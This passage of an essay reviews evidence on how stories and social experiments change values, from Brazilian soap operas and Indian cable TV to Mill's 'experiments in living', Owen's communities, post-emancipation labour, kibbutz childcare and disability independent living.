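Brazilian women had 5.8 children on average in 1970 and 2.9 in 1991. The government had no policy of limiting births, and for a time advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same years, the share of households with a television rose from 8 to 81 per cent. A single network, Globo, made nearly all the country's soap operas, or *novelas*. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) looked at 115 novelas that Globo broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the main female characters aged fifty or under, 72 per cent had no children and 21 per cent had one.

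Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, so La Ferrara and colleagues could compare births in the same area before and after it arrived. In the years they studied, about 100 of every 1,000 women had a baby each year. La Ferrara and colleagues estimate that there were about six fewer where people could receive Globo, a difference similar to that made by two more years of schooling. There was no effect among women under 25. Births fell by 8 per cent among women aged 25 to 34 and by 11 per cent among those aged 35 to 44, so women seem to have stopped having children sooner, without starting later.

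Several findings make it less likely that Globo simply went first to places that were modernizing anyway. Governments often gave broadcasting licences to political allies, for reasons that had little to do with family size. Births did not begin to fall before the signal arrived, and its arrival in a neighbouring area made no difference. A rival network that showed imported programmes from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect, which suggests that the content mattered as well as access to television. Parents evidently paid attention to the characters. According to a passage from the study quoted in Urban Demographics' *Media Exposure and Reproductive Behavior* (2013), the twenty most popular baby names in an area included a current *novela* character's name about 33 per cent of the time where people received Globo, and 8.5 per cent of the time where they didn't.

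The good here was a life with fewer children, and more generally a woman's freedom to want something besides motherhood. Many of Globo's writers opposed the military dictatorship, and they put working women, divorce and mockery of machismo into their plots. But Brazil's census takers did not ask about values, so we cannot tell whether a woman who stopped at three children had come to prefer a small family, or had wanted one all along and now saw that respectable people had them. The effect was also modest, since a 6 per cent reduction in births can explain only a small part of the fall in fertility of about a third between 1980 and 1991.

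### Cable television in India

In *The Power of TV* (2009), the economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 Indian villages, repeated each year from 2001 to 2003, in which women were asked directly about their attitudes. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the survey. After it arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife, less likely to want their next child to be a boy and less likely to be pregnant. They also reported more say over their own health care, household purchases and visits to friends. These changes happened within about a year, which is fast for attitudes that most scholars regard as deeply rooted.

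Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the published results, but found several weaknesses. Cable had no effect on women without any education, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. The measure of attitudes to beating combined six questions, and three showed no change. Answers changed most on a question that was meant to be about whether a man may beat his wife if her family doesn't provide the expected jewellery or money. Because a dowry murder was in the news, the interviewers instead asked about a wife who misused household money. About 80 per cent of women in Tamil Nadu accepted a beating on that ground, compared with 3 per cent who accepted one over dowry in a national survey.

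Without that question, the effect on attitudes to beating shrank and was only marginally significant. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, the effect disappeared. They also warn that a survey with so few newly connected villages can easily produce false positives. The findings on women's say in household decisions held up better. In an earlier reanalysis, *TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India*, they found that these gains occurred only in households without a television. These women must have watched at someone else's house, so going out and meeting other women may have mattered as much as the programmes. Jensen and Oster published a reply to the earlier reanalysis.

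Even if their results hold, they concern cable television as a whole, including news, advertisements and films. Brazil provides better evidence about stories. Rwanda is the only one of the three cases in which a researcher decided who heard what.

### *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Black Beauty*

Popular histories often credit Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin* with changing the world. The novel, published as a book in March 1852, is about enslaved people in Kentucky and Louisiana. Its most affecting scenes show owners selling children away from their parents. Stowe wanted white readers to see that family life was as precious to enslaved people as to themselves. The book sold about 300,000 copies in the United States in its first year and many more in Britain. Southern writers replied with novels about contented slaves and kind masters. In 1857 a Maryland court sentenced Samuel Green,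 a free black minister, to ten years in prison for owning a copy of Stowe's novel.

The best-known evidence of the influence of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* is a story that Abraham Lincoln, on meeting Harriet Beecher Stowe in 1862, called her the little woman who wrote the book that started the war. The scholar Daniel Vollaro found no printed version of the story before 1896, the year Stowe died. Her own letter about the visit doesn't mention the remark.

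Election results don't show that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* suddenly converted voters to the antislavery cause. In November 1852, eight months after the book came out, the antislavery Free Soil Party won about 5 per cent of the presidential vote, down from 10 per cent in 1848. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the party's 1848 candidate was a former president. But Northern voters moved toward antislavery parties in large numbers only after Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery in 1854. Reading Stowe may have made people readier to object, but nobody measured this, and slaveholders' fury at the book shows only that they feared it.

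Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty* (1877) is the life story of a working horse, told by the horse. Sewell said she wrote it to encourage kindness towards horses, and one of her targets was the bearing rein, a strap that forced a carriage horse to hold its head painfully high for the sake of fashion. The good she promoted, an animal's freedom from needless pain, had organized defenders well before her novel, though legend credits the book with ending the bearing rein. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, campaigners founded what became the RSPCA in 1824, and Edward Flower was publishing pamphlets against bearing reins in the 1870s.

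Sewell's book became a tool of this movement. In 1890 George Angell, the founder of the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, published an American edition, advertised it as the *Uncle Tom's Cabin* of the horse and distributed huge numbers of copies, many of them to people who worked with horses. This campaign is well documented. Bearing reins did go out of fashion, but no one seems to have counted them before and after, and cars replaced carriages within a few decades.

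A modern experiment nearly tests what Sewell hoped to do. In *Literary Fiction Influences Attitudes toward Animal Welfare*, Wojciech Małecki and colleagues (2016) gave about 900 people a passage from a novel in which someone abuses an animal, and gave a similar number a passage unrelated to animals. The first group then expressed more concern for animal welfare. This is direct evidence that a story can shift a moral attitude, at least for the few minutes before readers fill in a questionnaire. The researchers did not measure whether anyone treated an animal differently.

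### *The Birth of a Nation*

In 1901 Thomas Dixon, a Southern preacher, saw a stage version of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and was so angry that he wrote novels in reply. D. W. Griffith turned one of them, *The Clansman*, into *The Birth of a Nation* (1915), the first American blockbuster. The film presents the Ku Klux Klan, which terrorized black Southerners after the Civil War, as heroes who rescue white women and restore order. The original Klan had disappeared by then, but a new one formed in Georgia a few months after the premiere.

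The film toured the country as a roadshow for five years, reaching different towns at different times. Ang used this timing in *The Birth of a Nation* (2023), much as La Ferrara's team used Globo's expansion. He compared violence in a county just after the film arrived with trends in other areas, some nearby in the same state and some further away, as he explained in an interview for EconoFact's *Tracing the Impact of Early Popular Media on Racial Hate* (2023). Lynchings and race riots rose sharply. According to an article from the Harvard Kennedy School, where Ang teaches, they became five times as likely as usual, and counties on the tour were three times as likely to have a Klan chapter afterwards.

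Timing alone can't show that the film caused the Klan's growth, because distributors may have chosen towns where racist feeling was already strong. Ang therefore looked at where theatres stood before the film's release. A town with a suitable theatre was more likely to get the film, whatever its racial politics, and these places had more support for the Klan in the 1920s. They still have more hate groups and hate crimes a century later. This last claim is the hardest to support with this method, because theatres stood in larger and busier towns, which could have differed from their neighbours in many ways over a hundred years. Lynchings and riots were also rare in any one county and month, so a fivefold increase may rest on a small number of events. Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, challenges Ang's analysis of all three outcomes. The immediate rise in violence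 is the most convincing, because it is hard to think of another cause that would have followed the film from town to town.

Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation Narratives*, studied the same screenings and found that the film had effects besides violence. Public language became more patriotic and less divisive, more men enlisted in the armed forces, and the culture of the two sides in the Civil War grew more alike. Many white Americans had not shared national unity as a good since 1861. Griffith helped them value it through a story that cast black Americans as the common threat.

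## What did Mill mean by experiments in living, and what can one prove?

A storyteller can make almost any way of life look attractive, as Griffith did with the Klan's. People can also find out what a way of life is worth by living it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should leave people room to do this, so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". He thought that all real knowledge, including knowledge of right and wrong, comes from observation and experience.

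### The case for trying

Mill's chapter on experiments in living follows his chapter on freedom of opinion. He asks whether the same reasons apply to acting on an opinion, and decides that they do as long as people act at their own risk. Someone may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but may not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Within that limit, Mill thinks people should try different ways of living, because they are fallible and most of their truths are only half-truths.

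Mill treats custom as evidence of what earlier people learned from experience, and thinks it deserves some deference. But their experience may have been narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, their customs may not suit someone with a different character or in different circumstances. Mill observes that a man can't get a coat to fit unless it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and doubts that it is easier to fit him with a life. He adds that people who follow a custom merely because it is the custom get no practice in choosing, even when the custom is a good one.

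These arguments point to two kinds of discovery. Someone may find a way of life that most others would do well to adopt, if people are fallible, or one that suits a few and would make the rest miserable, if people differ. Mill hopes for both, though he expects that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others took them up. He also argues that the rest of society can't work out the answer beforehand, because unoriginal people can't see what originality would do for them, and anything they could foresee wouldn't count as original.

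Mill thought such experiments were hard in Victorian England because people asked what others of their rank usually did, and it no longer occurred to them to want anything else. Eccentrics risked gossip, and a court might even declare them insane and give their property to their relatives. Mill faced disapproval himself. He was close for about twenty years to Harriet Taylor, a married woman whose husband had agreed to the arrangement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, the supposed scandal set many of his friends against him before the two married in 1851.

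Mill takes his historical evidence from Europe. He argues that its classes and nations differed greatly and never managed to force everyone to live the same way, so each eventually adopted good things that the others had found. He claims that China had stood still for thousands of years because it had made its people all alike. This caricatures Chinese history. The comparison also breaks the rules of evidence that Mill had set out in an earlier book, because Europe and China differed in many other ways.

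### An experiment on a child

Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, takes Mill's life as the model of an experiment in living, which his father, James Mill, conducted. James Mill was an ally of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, which judges actions by the happiness they produce. Bentham identified happiness with pleasure and, according to *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature*, held that pleasures do not differ in quality and that it is arbitrary which objects give people pleasure. On this view, pushpin, a children's game, is as good as poetry if it pleases people as much.

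If people can learn to take pleasure in anything, a teacher can try to train them to take pleasure in the good of humanity. James Mill started his son John Stuart on Greek at three and Latin at eight, and intended him to lead the next generation of radical reformers. The younger Mill recalls in his *Autobiography* that his teachers relied on praise and blame, reward and punishment. For some years the plan seemed to work. He first read Bentham at fifteen, and from then on he wanted to reform the world and expected to find happiness in doing so.

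In the autumn of 1826, when he was twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted happened at that instant. The answer was "No!" He went on working and making speeches out of habit, but took no pleasure in anything and did not think he could bear to live like that for more than a year. He blamed his training in analysis. His teachers had taught him to associate pleasure with good causes, but he thought the association was artificial, and that analysis separates ideas joined only by accident. He still believed that caring about mankind was one of the surest sources of happiness, but believing it "did not give me the feeling".

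Within about six months, Mill happened to read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. He wept at a scene in which Marmontel, still a boy, has just lost his father and promises to be everything to his family, and he realized that he could still feel. He recovered slowly, with relapses that lasted months. In the autumn of 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a pleasure in quiet contemplation that did not depend on struggle and survived analysis. He came to recognize the cultivation of feeling as a good, and for the first time counted it among the main things people need to live well.

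Anderson reads this history as a test of Bentham's theory of the good. Mill's upbringing put the theory into practice about as fully as anyone could, and it left him with nothing he wanted to live for. The theory also didn't help him understand what was wrong, since it allowed only for differences in the amount of pleasure. He later came to rank some goods, such as beauty and dignity, above others. On this view, people enjoy these goods because they see their excellence, so a teacher can't create the same enjoyment with rewards.

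Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, quotes the criterion that Anderson draws from Mill's case. A conception of the good passes if the person finds it compelling and if it is "capable of explaining and resolving her predicament". It isn't enough for her to cheer up after a holiday without understanding the crisis, or to understand it and stay miserable. Mill's new view both explains and resolves his crisis, at least as he tells it. If feelings need cultivation, that explains why an education that neglected them failed him and why poetry helped.

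### Doubts about the result

Some facts in Mill's account fit this reading badly. He was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question, and he thought everybody was liable to such moods. Perhaps he was depressed, and any philosophy would have seemed empty to him that autumn. His mood also began to lift well before he read Wordsworth. Mill writes that he was never again subject to habitual depression after Wordsworth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that such episodes recurred throughout his life. If so, the new view resolved his predicament less completely than he believed.

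The nearest thing to a comparison is Mill's friend and fellow reformer John Roebuck, who read the same Wordsworth poems that changed Mill's idea of the good but did not change his own. Roebuck loved music and painting, but when Mill persuaded him to read the poems, he dismissed them as being about flowers and butterflies. He preferred Byron, who had only made Mill feel worse. Roebuck never accepted that the arts could help form a person's character, and he wanted to deaden his feelings rather than cultivate them.

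It is also hard to say which of Mill's beliefs had failed. He insists that he never stopped regarding happiness as the end of life, but he decided that people reach it only by aiming at something else. He also thought his teachers had gone about their work superficially, and a follower of Bentham could agree and suggest better methods. The breakdown tested Bentham's theory of pleasure, James Mill's psychology and a childhood spent on Greek grammar all at once, so we can't tell from it which of them to reject. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* supports Anderson, since it traces the crisis to Mill's realization that nobody could live by Bentham's account.

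Anderson's criterion may also accept too much. Mill compares his mood in 1826 to that of converts to Methodism when they first feel convinced of their sin. The converts have a crisis, an explanation of it and a way out, and they find the result entirely compelling. Methodism seems to pass the test as well as Wordsworth does, although Mill had no religious belief. He might reply that different people need different lives, as they need different coats. That is a good answer about tastes, but whether God exists doesn't depend on what suits a person.

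### Many trials instead of one

Muldoon's *Expanding the justificatory framework of Mill's experiments in living* (2015) applies Mill's idea to whole groups. Philosophers in the tradition of John Rawls try to justify political arrangements with reasons that all reasonable citizens share. Muldoon instead bases the justification on people's ability to reject the consensus and try something else. In his account, diverse groups experiment without end, discovering new terms for living together and new ideas of what is worth having.

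In a later book, *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Muldoon describes justice as a series of temporary bargains. Frazer's (2017) review of the same title repeats the book's example of a grocery shop. Vegans notice which foods contain animal products, observant Jews notice what is kosher and dieters notice calories. No single way of sorting the shelves is best, but a grocer who consults all three groups will learn more than one who consults only dieters. In *Perspectives That Matter*, Fumagalli (2019) explains that Muldoon considers a moral belief stronger when people can support it from several such perspectives.

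Anderson asks whether a particular person can live by a conception of the good, while Muldoon asks whether a society keeps discovering better arrangements. A society could do well by Muldoon's standard even if most of its experiments failed, because other people would learn from the failures.

If most trials fail, it matters how many there are and how much they differ. Mill praised liberty for creating "as many possible independent centres of improvement as there are individuals". An example with invented numbers shows why "independent" matters. Suppose each trial has a 1 per cent chance of revealing an overlooked good. The chance that 100 independent trials all reveal nothing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one reveals a good.

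Now suppose that the 100 groups copy ten templates, with ten groups to each template, and that groups using the same template get the same result. There are then effectively only ten trials, and the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or just under 10 per cent. The average number of successful groups is one in both cases, but when groups copy one another, usually none succeed, and any success is shared by all ten groups using that template. Mill worried about this kind of copying. He noticed that his contemporaries were happy to change how they dressed once or twice a year, as long as they all changed together.

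Variety helps a society find new goods, but copying is useful for checking them, because a trial can look like a success by luck. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this happens in 5 per cent of the trials that reveal nothing. Then 100 independent trials would produce about five false successes and one real one. If new groups repeated all six, and the real good appeared again, the chance that any of the false ones also succeeded again would be less than one in four.

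### The missing comparison

Repeating an experiment in living can't correct an error that every group makes. To know whether a way of life made people happy, we have to know how they would have fared without it. In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill argued that nobody could establish such effects for whole societies by experiment. The best method compares two cases alike in every respect but one. To find out whether import duties make a nation rich, we would need two nations with the same resources, character, habits and laws, only one of which taxed imports. Mill thought such a pair was impossible even in principle. A nation's laws grow out of its circumstances and opinions, so two nations alike in everything else would have the same import duties too.

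The other methods do no better. Several prosperous nations might have nothing in common except import duties, but each may have prospered for a different reason, since prosperity has many causes. Even if governments could run experiments whenever they liked, conditions would change before the results came in.

This seems to conflict with Mill's wish to see ways of life "proved practically", but the two books are compatible if a trial proves something more limited than that phrase suggests. One successful case can't show what caused the success, but it can refute a claim that success is impossible, and defenders of custom often make such claims. If everyone says that a woman without children must be miserable, one contented woman without children proves them wrong.

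She doesn't prove that other women would be as contented. People who choose an unusual life tend to differ from those who don't. They may be bolder or richer, or the usual life may have suited them especially badly. Mill would expect this, since he wanted people to choose lives that fit them, but their success is therefore evidence mainly about people like them. Those who stay in a community are also likely to be happier with it than those who left, so a visitor who talks only to members will get too favourable a picture.

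Researchers can reduce these problems by using the methods they use to study readers and television audiences, and by tracing the people who left. But people who set out to live differently seldom keep the records this requires. Schliesser points out that Robert Owen, the factory owner who presented his village at New Lanark as an experiment, did not publish his data.

### Who can judge the outcome?

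A way of life also changes the people who try it. A monk who has spent ten years in silence may love it because silence is good, or because anyone would come to love it after ten years. James Mill set out to produce certain tastes in his son. If he had succeeded, his son would have grown up a contented reformer, but that contentment would have been weak evidence for Bentham's views, because his father had trained him to feel it. The son's actual breakdown is better evidence because it went against the training.

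People who have never tried anything unusual are not neutral judges either, since custom has shaped their tastes. Mill thought many of them no longer had any inclinations of their own. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed relying on people who know both of the pleasures being compared. This helps, but experience of one way of life may spoil a person's enjoyment of another and make their comparison unfair.

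The judges also have to agree on what counts as going well. A follower of Bentham would add up the pleasures. A Calvinist, as Mill describes the doctrine, thinks obedience is the only good people are capable of, and would call a happy life of self-assertion a failure however long it lasted. Each is likely to find that the trial confirms what he already believed.

Anderson compares ideas about the good to the theoretical terms of a science. Scientists rely on theory to interpret their instruments, yet the results can still surprise them. Mill judged his life by happiness, as his father had taught him to, and found it a disaster. A failure like this should trouble even a person who accepts the theory. A success is less persuasive to outsiders, because they may reject the standard used to judge it.

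### People who did not volunteer

Mill meant his principle for people who have reached "the maturity of [their] faculties" and act at their own risk, but his father's experiment on him began when he was three. No one can bring up a child without some idea of a good life, and Mill agrees that adults should teach the young what experience has shown. But children can't refuse to take part in their parents' experiments, and they have to live with the results.

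Frazer raises a similar objection to Muldoon. When a society experiments with its laws, it puts people who never agreed to the experiment at risk, and the worst dangers come from experiments with individual rights. Lawmakers may later repeal a ban on headscarves, but too late for some of the women who lived under it. Victims of worse experiments may not survive to receive compensation. Frazer would therefore keep basic rights out of the bargaining, as Mill did. Muldoon's defenders could answer that keeping an unjust law also harms people who never agreed to it. That is a good reason to let people try new protections, but a much weaker reason to let a majority bargain away existing ones.

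Muldoon also assumes that people who lose by an arrangement will withdraw from it. Fumagalli doubts that withdrawing is so easy. Vulnerable members of a religious minority, for example, may find it very hard to challenge a private religious tribunal in the ordinary courts, and people who break a group's informal rules often face severe social penalties. If unhappy members can neither leave nor complain, they suffer an injustice, and the evidence is distorted because the group looks more successful than it is.

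### Pressure from the neighbours

Outsiders can also distort an experiment in living. Swan (2007), in *When Experiments in Living Go Awry*, asks what people may do about a neighbour whose way of life seems to have gone badly wrong. Under Mill's harm principle, they may not coerce him, by law or by organized public opinion, if his conduct affects only himself. They may still argue with him, avoid him and warn others about him.

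Swan imagines a small town in which John openly takes up a practice that most people there consider immoral. One faction wants to gather outside his house, bang pots and pans and shout insults. Another wants the whole town to shun him until he promises to stop. Mill would condemn both plans. Other residents act on their own, some by talking to John about the latest research on his habit, and some by keeping away from him and advising their friends to do the same. Mill would allow this. But if enough people do it, John may end up as isolated as if the town had organized to shun him. Protecting him would mean interfering with his neighbours' freedom to choose their own company.

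Swan's solution is to ask whether the neighbours respect John's individuality, whatever effect they have on it. In one of his cases, Prudence argues with John honestly and politely. John isn't convinced, but he changes his public behaviour because he hates confrontation. Swan thinks Prudence has done nothing wrong, but would have if she had tried to deceive John, even if he had seen through it. Swan admits that liberals who accept this view must tolerate more social pressure than they usually do. He also thinks some pressure is useful, because people who never face criticism may not develop much character.

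This answer settles whether to blame Prudence, but not whether John's way of life was any good. He gave it up in public because he dislikes arguments, and a visitor the next year would probably count it as a failed experiment. A more stubborn man might have kept it up even if it did him no good. Mill noticed that his contemporaries let one another like or dislike chess, rowing and smoking because there were too many people on each side to suppress. That may be one reason people who want to live differently so often do it in groups.

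## What have people learned by trying out new ways of living?

### New Lanark and New Harmony

Robert Owen tried to reform two communities, a Scottish mill village whose workers depended on him for their jobs and an American town full of volunteers. He and his partners bought the cotton mills at New Lanark from his father-in-law, David Dale, and he began managing them in 1800. The company also owned the village, so he could change the workers' houses, shop and schools as well as their jobs. He stopped hiring children under ten, shortened the working day and in 1816 opened a school that took children almost as soon as they could walk. Supervisors hung a small wooden block beside each worker and turned it daily so that its colour showed the worker's conduct the day before, from black for bad to white for excellent.

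Owen wanted an orderly, friendly community where children spent their early years at school instead of at a machine. Schliesser points out that Owen was much less interested in workers discovering for themselves how to live. He expected them to remain workers, and the school taught them his principles from an early age. Nobody asked the villagers whether the trial had succeeded. Owen judged it by their conduct, and his partners judged it by the profits, which were high. Nearly 20,000 people signed the visitors' book between 1815 and 1825.

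Owen said he was testing principles that applied to all people at all times, and that the village mattered much less. One reason he called Dale's earlier improvements a "partial" experiment was that Dale had left much of the supervision to others.

In 1825 Owen bought the town of New Harmony, Indiana, and invited almost anyone to join him in building a community of equals. About 800 people arrived within months. Owen then went back to Britain for half a year and left others in charge, though he had criticized Dale for doing the same. Early in 1826 the members adopted a constitution that put property in common. They quarrelled over how to credit each person's work and split into smaller groups. In the spring of 1827 Owen admitted that the community, which had cost him most of his fortune, had failed.

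Robert Owen blamed the failure of New Harmony, his cooperative community in Indiana, on the members' upbringing in a competitive society. His son Robert Dale Owen recalled too many "lazy theorists" among them. Josiah Warren, a musician who had joined with his family, concluded that common property had caused the quarrels because it made every private disagreement a public matter. He later founded communities in which each household owned its own goods.

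The town's previous owners make Warren's explanation doubtful. The followers of George Rapp, a German religious sect, had held property in common on the same land for ten years and prospered. But they also shared a faith, practised celibacy and obeyed one leader. The anthropologist Richard Sosis later compared 200 nineteenth-century American communes and found that the religious ones lasted much longer on average than the secular ones.

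The parts of New Lanark that spread were ones other people could copy without accepting Owen's philosophy. Reformers hired one of his teachers to open an infant school in London, and many more infant schools followed. In 1819 Parliament barred children under nine from working in cotton mills, a weaker version of a law Owen had campaigned for.

### Free labour after slavery

Governments that abolished slavery also expected to teach workers how to behave, but the freed people had firm ideas about what freedom should include. The good at stake was control over one's own labour. Anderson uses these cases to argue that an experiment in living is more likely to correct moral bias if everyone affected helps to set it up and interpret it. Moral bias occurs when people's own power or interests distort their judgement.

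Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791 in what The New York Review of Books calls the largest and most successful slave revolt in history. In 1793, French commissioners who were losing control of the colony abolished slavery. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became the colony's ruler, issued a constitution in 1801. Kaisary (2015), in *Hercules, the Hydra, and the 1801 Constitution of Toussaint Louverture*, calls it contradictory because it guaranteed freedom from slavery but kept the plantation system. Field workers received a share of the crop, and soldiers made them stay on the estates. Toussaint needed exports to pay for the army that protected their freedom, but many workers thought that free people could leave and farm their own plots.

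Later rulers tried again to tie people to the estates, most notably with the Rural Code of 1826, but rural Haitians largely evaded it, and Haiti became a country of small farmers. Foreign observers judged black freedom a failure because sugar exports had collapsed. They seldom took into account the war's destruction or the 150 million francs that France demanded in 1825 in return for recognizing Haiti's independence.

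British politicians had Haiti in mind when they freed about 800,000 people in their own colonies. Booth (2023), in *A New System of Restraint*, writes that abolitionists, officials and free Jamaicans all saw the Haitian Revolution as a bloody catastrophe and wanted an orderly process. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary, called emancipation a "mighty experiment". Under the emancipation act, which took effect in 1834, most freed people had to go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" for four to six years. According to *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, most supporters of emancipation assumed that slavery had kept people from learning the value of wages and that someone would have to teach them. The act also banned most of the tactics workers could have used to bargain, such as working slowly.

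Planters expected that free black people would do only enough work to feed themselves. American abolitionists hoped to use the results of emancipation as evidence against slavery at home. They set two tests, which Gabriel (2023) describes in the *Introduction* to a history of the debate: whether free workers were more productive than slaves, and whether emancipation had improved the freed people's morals, schooling and religion. Both sides gathered evidence, and abolitionists sent envoys to the islands to report back. Neither test measured whether the freed people were living as they wished.

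Apprentices complained to magistrates, testified to visiting reformers and refused to work on the old terms, and Britain ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early for field workers. Antigua had already shown that the scheme was unnecessary. Its legislature freed all enslaved people at once in 1834, and King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system* records that this succeeded.

The sugar figures don't support Sauer's view that comparing free Jamaican sugar workers with enslaved Cuban ones gave abolitionists powerful new evidence that free labour was feasible. Jamaica's output fell by about half in the decade after emancipation, while Cuba's slave plantations expanded. Output held up in Antigua and Barbados, where planters owned nearly all the land and freed people had few other ways to live. In Jamaica, thousands of families left the estates, bought or occupied land in the hills, and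 grew food for themselves and for the markets. They worked hard, contrary to the planters' prediction, but much of their work no longer produced sugar. The experiment in Jamaica looked like a failure by the abolitionists' first test, largely because the workers had gained what they wanted.

Jamaican labourers had little power to make officials share their view. Age of Revolutions (2017) describes how they complained to the governor, Edward Eyre, about low pay and unjust courts. He told them through a proxy to use the "proper channels" and get back to the cane fields. After an uprising at Morant Bay in October 1865, troops killed more than 400 people.

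That year the United States began the same argument on a larger scale. A Southern newspaper said the former slave should learn that he was "free, but free only to labor". Foner's *The Meaning of Freedom in the Age of Emancipation* (1994) describes how Southern states wrote this view into the Black Codes, which punished vagrancy and made it a crime to break a labour contract. Republicans in Congress took the more generous view that a free man owned "the fruits of his labor", could sign contracts and go to court on equal terms, and would rise by hard work. But few of them would give him land, and they assured one another that ending involuntary servitude would not affect a husband's right to his wife's services.

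Former slaves wanted more than a contract. A group in South Carolina, quoted in a textbook from Macmillan, asked for land and to live under neither an owner nor "a driver with his Whip". Former slaves also searched for relatives whom owners had sold away, set up schools, and left the churches that white people controlled. W. W. Norton's *What visions of freedom did the former slaves and slaveholders pursue* reports that 42,000 black Methodists worshipped in racially mixed churches in South Carolina before the Civil War, but only 600 did by the end of Reconstruction, the period of federal intervention in the South that lasted until 1877.

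Planters wanted freed people to keep working in gangs under an overseer. Many refused, and the usual compromise was sharecropping, in which a family worked its own plot and handed over part of the crop as rent. Sharecropping gave families some control over their hours and over who worked in the fields, though many fell into debts that tied them to the landlord.

Anderson concludes that in all three countries freed people's demands produced more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments would have. Nobody can observe the alternative, but the records of what each group asked for support her conclusion. White reformers mostly offered wages and contracts, while freed people also asked for land, family life and independence from overseers. These gains proved fragile in the United States, where landlords and legislators could define free labour much as they liked once Southern states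 had stopped most black men from voting, around 1900.

### Children's houses on the kibbutz

The founders of the kibbutz, a type of Jewish collective farm that began in Palestine in 1910, lived in the experiment they designed. On most kibbutzim, children slept in a separate house with others of their age from early infancy. A trained caregiver looked after them by day, and they spent a few hours with their parents in the late afternoon. Members hoped this would free women to work as men's equals and help children grow up cooperative and independent of parental authority. The arrangement also saved money and labour in poor settlements.

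Foreign researchers came to see how kibbutz children turned out. The psychologist Bruno Bettelheim visited in 1964. In *The Children of the Dream* (1969), he reported that the young people were loyal, hard-working and seldom delinquent, but he thought they found deep intimacy difficult. His visit lasted only seven weeks, and he had no comparison group.

Abraham Sagi and colleagues made a better comparison in 1994. They studied 48 kibbutz infants who had similar care during the day. About half slept in the children's house, where one or two women listened for all the kibbutz's babies over an intercom, and the rest slept at home. The researchers briefly separated each infant from its mother and observed its behaviour when she returned. Of the infants who slept at home, 80 per cent showed a secure attachment, meaning that they sought comfort from her and settled, compared with 48 per cent of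 those who slept in the children's house. Each kibbutz had one rule for everybody, so the difference is harder to attribute to the kind of parents who used each arrangement. The result suggests that the problem was the night-time arrangement, and it is very weak evidence against shared care during the day.

The kibbutz founders' hope of equality between men and women failed because men did not take their turn in the children's houses, which the founders could have foreseen. In *Women in the Kibbutz* (1975), the anthropologists Lionel Tiger and Joseph Shepher used records on more than 30,000 people and found that women worked overwhelmingly in nurseries, schools, kitchens and laundries. They attributed much of this to biology. But the kibbutz moved childcare from mothers to other women, so it can't show what would happen if men shared the work.

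Mothers led the demand to bring children home at night. Members debated it in their general assemblies and voted, one kibbutz after another, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. Some kibbutzim delayed because they would have to build bigger apartments. Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991 persuaded many of the remaining parents to keep their children close, and by the end of the decade communal sleeping had disappeared. Members had learned that they valued evenings and nights with their children more than the theory allowed. They kept the children's houses as day nurseries.

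### Independent living at Berkeley

When Ed Roberts applied to the University of California at Berkeley in 1962, an official reportedly told him, "We've tried cripples before and it didn't work." Polio had left Roberts paralysed below the neck, and he slept in an iron lung, a machine that breathed for him. The state's rehabilitation agency had at first refused to pay for his studies because it thought he would never hold a job. The university let him live in the campus hospital, and other severely disabled students joined him there over the next few years.

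Rehabilitation professionals at the time measured independence by what patients could do without help, such as washing, dressing and eating. By that standard Roberts could never be independent. But the state paid for attendants, and the students hired, trained and dismissed them themselves. They found that with reliable help and a powered wheelchair they could go to lectures, parties and political meetings. In 1969, when a state counsellor tried to remove two students whose progress she thought too slow, the residents organized, went to the newspapers and won.

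Gerben DeJong, a researcher who described the independent living movement in 1979, illustrated its idea of independence with an example. One person takes two hours to dress alone and is then too tired to go out. Another dresses in fifteen minutes with an attendant's help and leaves for work. The first person scores higher on the older measure of independence, but the students considered the second more independent because they had come to see independence as control over the help one receives.

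In 1972 the former students and their friends opened the Center for Independent Living in Berkeley. Disabled people ran it, and it found attendants, repaired wheelchairs and gave advice on housing and benefits. Congress began to fund similar centres in 1978, and there are now several hundred in the United States.

The first students were young, determined and clever enough to get into Berkeley, so their success didn't prove that other disabled people would want the same control or benefit from it. Arkansas began a better test in 1998, when it offered about 2,000 elderly and disabled people on Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, a chance to manage their own care. Researchers randomly gave half of them a monthly allowance to hire helpers, including relatives, while the rest relied on agencies. The people with allowances were more satisfied and had fewer unmet needs, and their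 health was no worse. Part of the benefit came from getting care at all, since agencies were short of staff. Neither experiment settled how much say the attendants should have, and most attendants earn very little.

### Desegregated schools

The Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954 that states could not segregate public schools by race. Judges and school boards ran the experiment in integration that followed. For many black families, the good at stake was an equal education. In *Democratic Experiments*, the philosopher Fuerstein is interested in a further good, white Americans' recognition that black Americans' concerns matter as much as their own.

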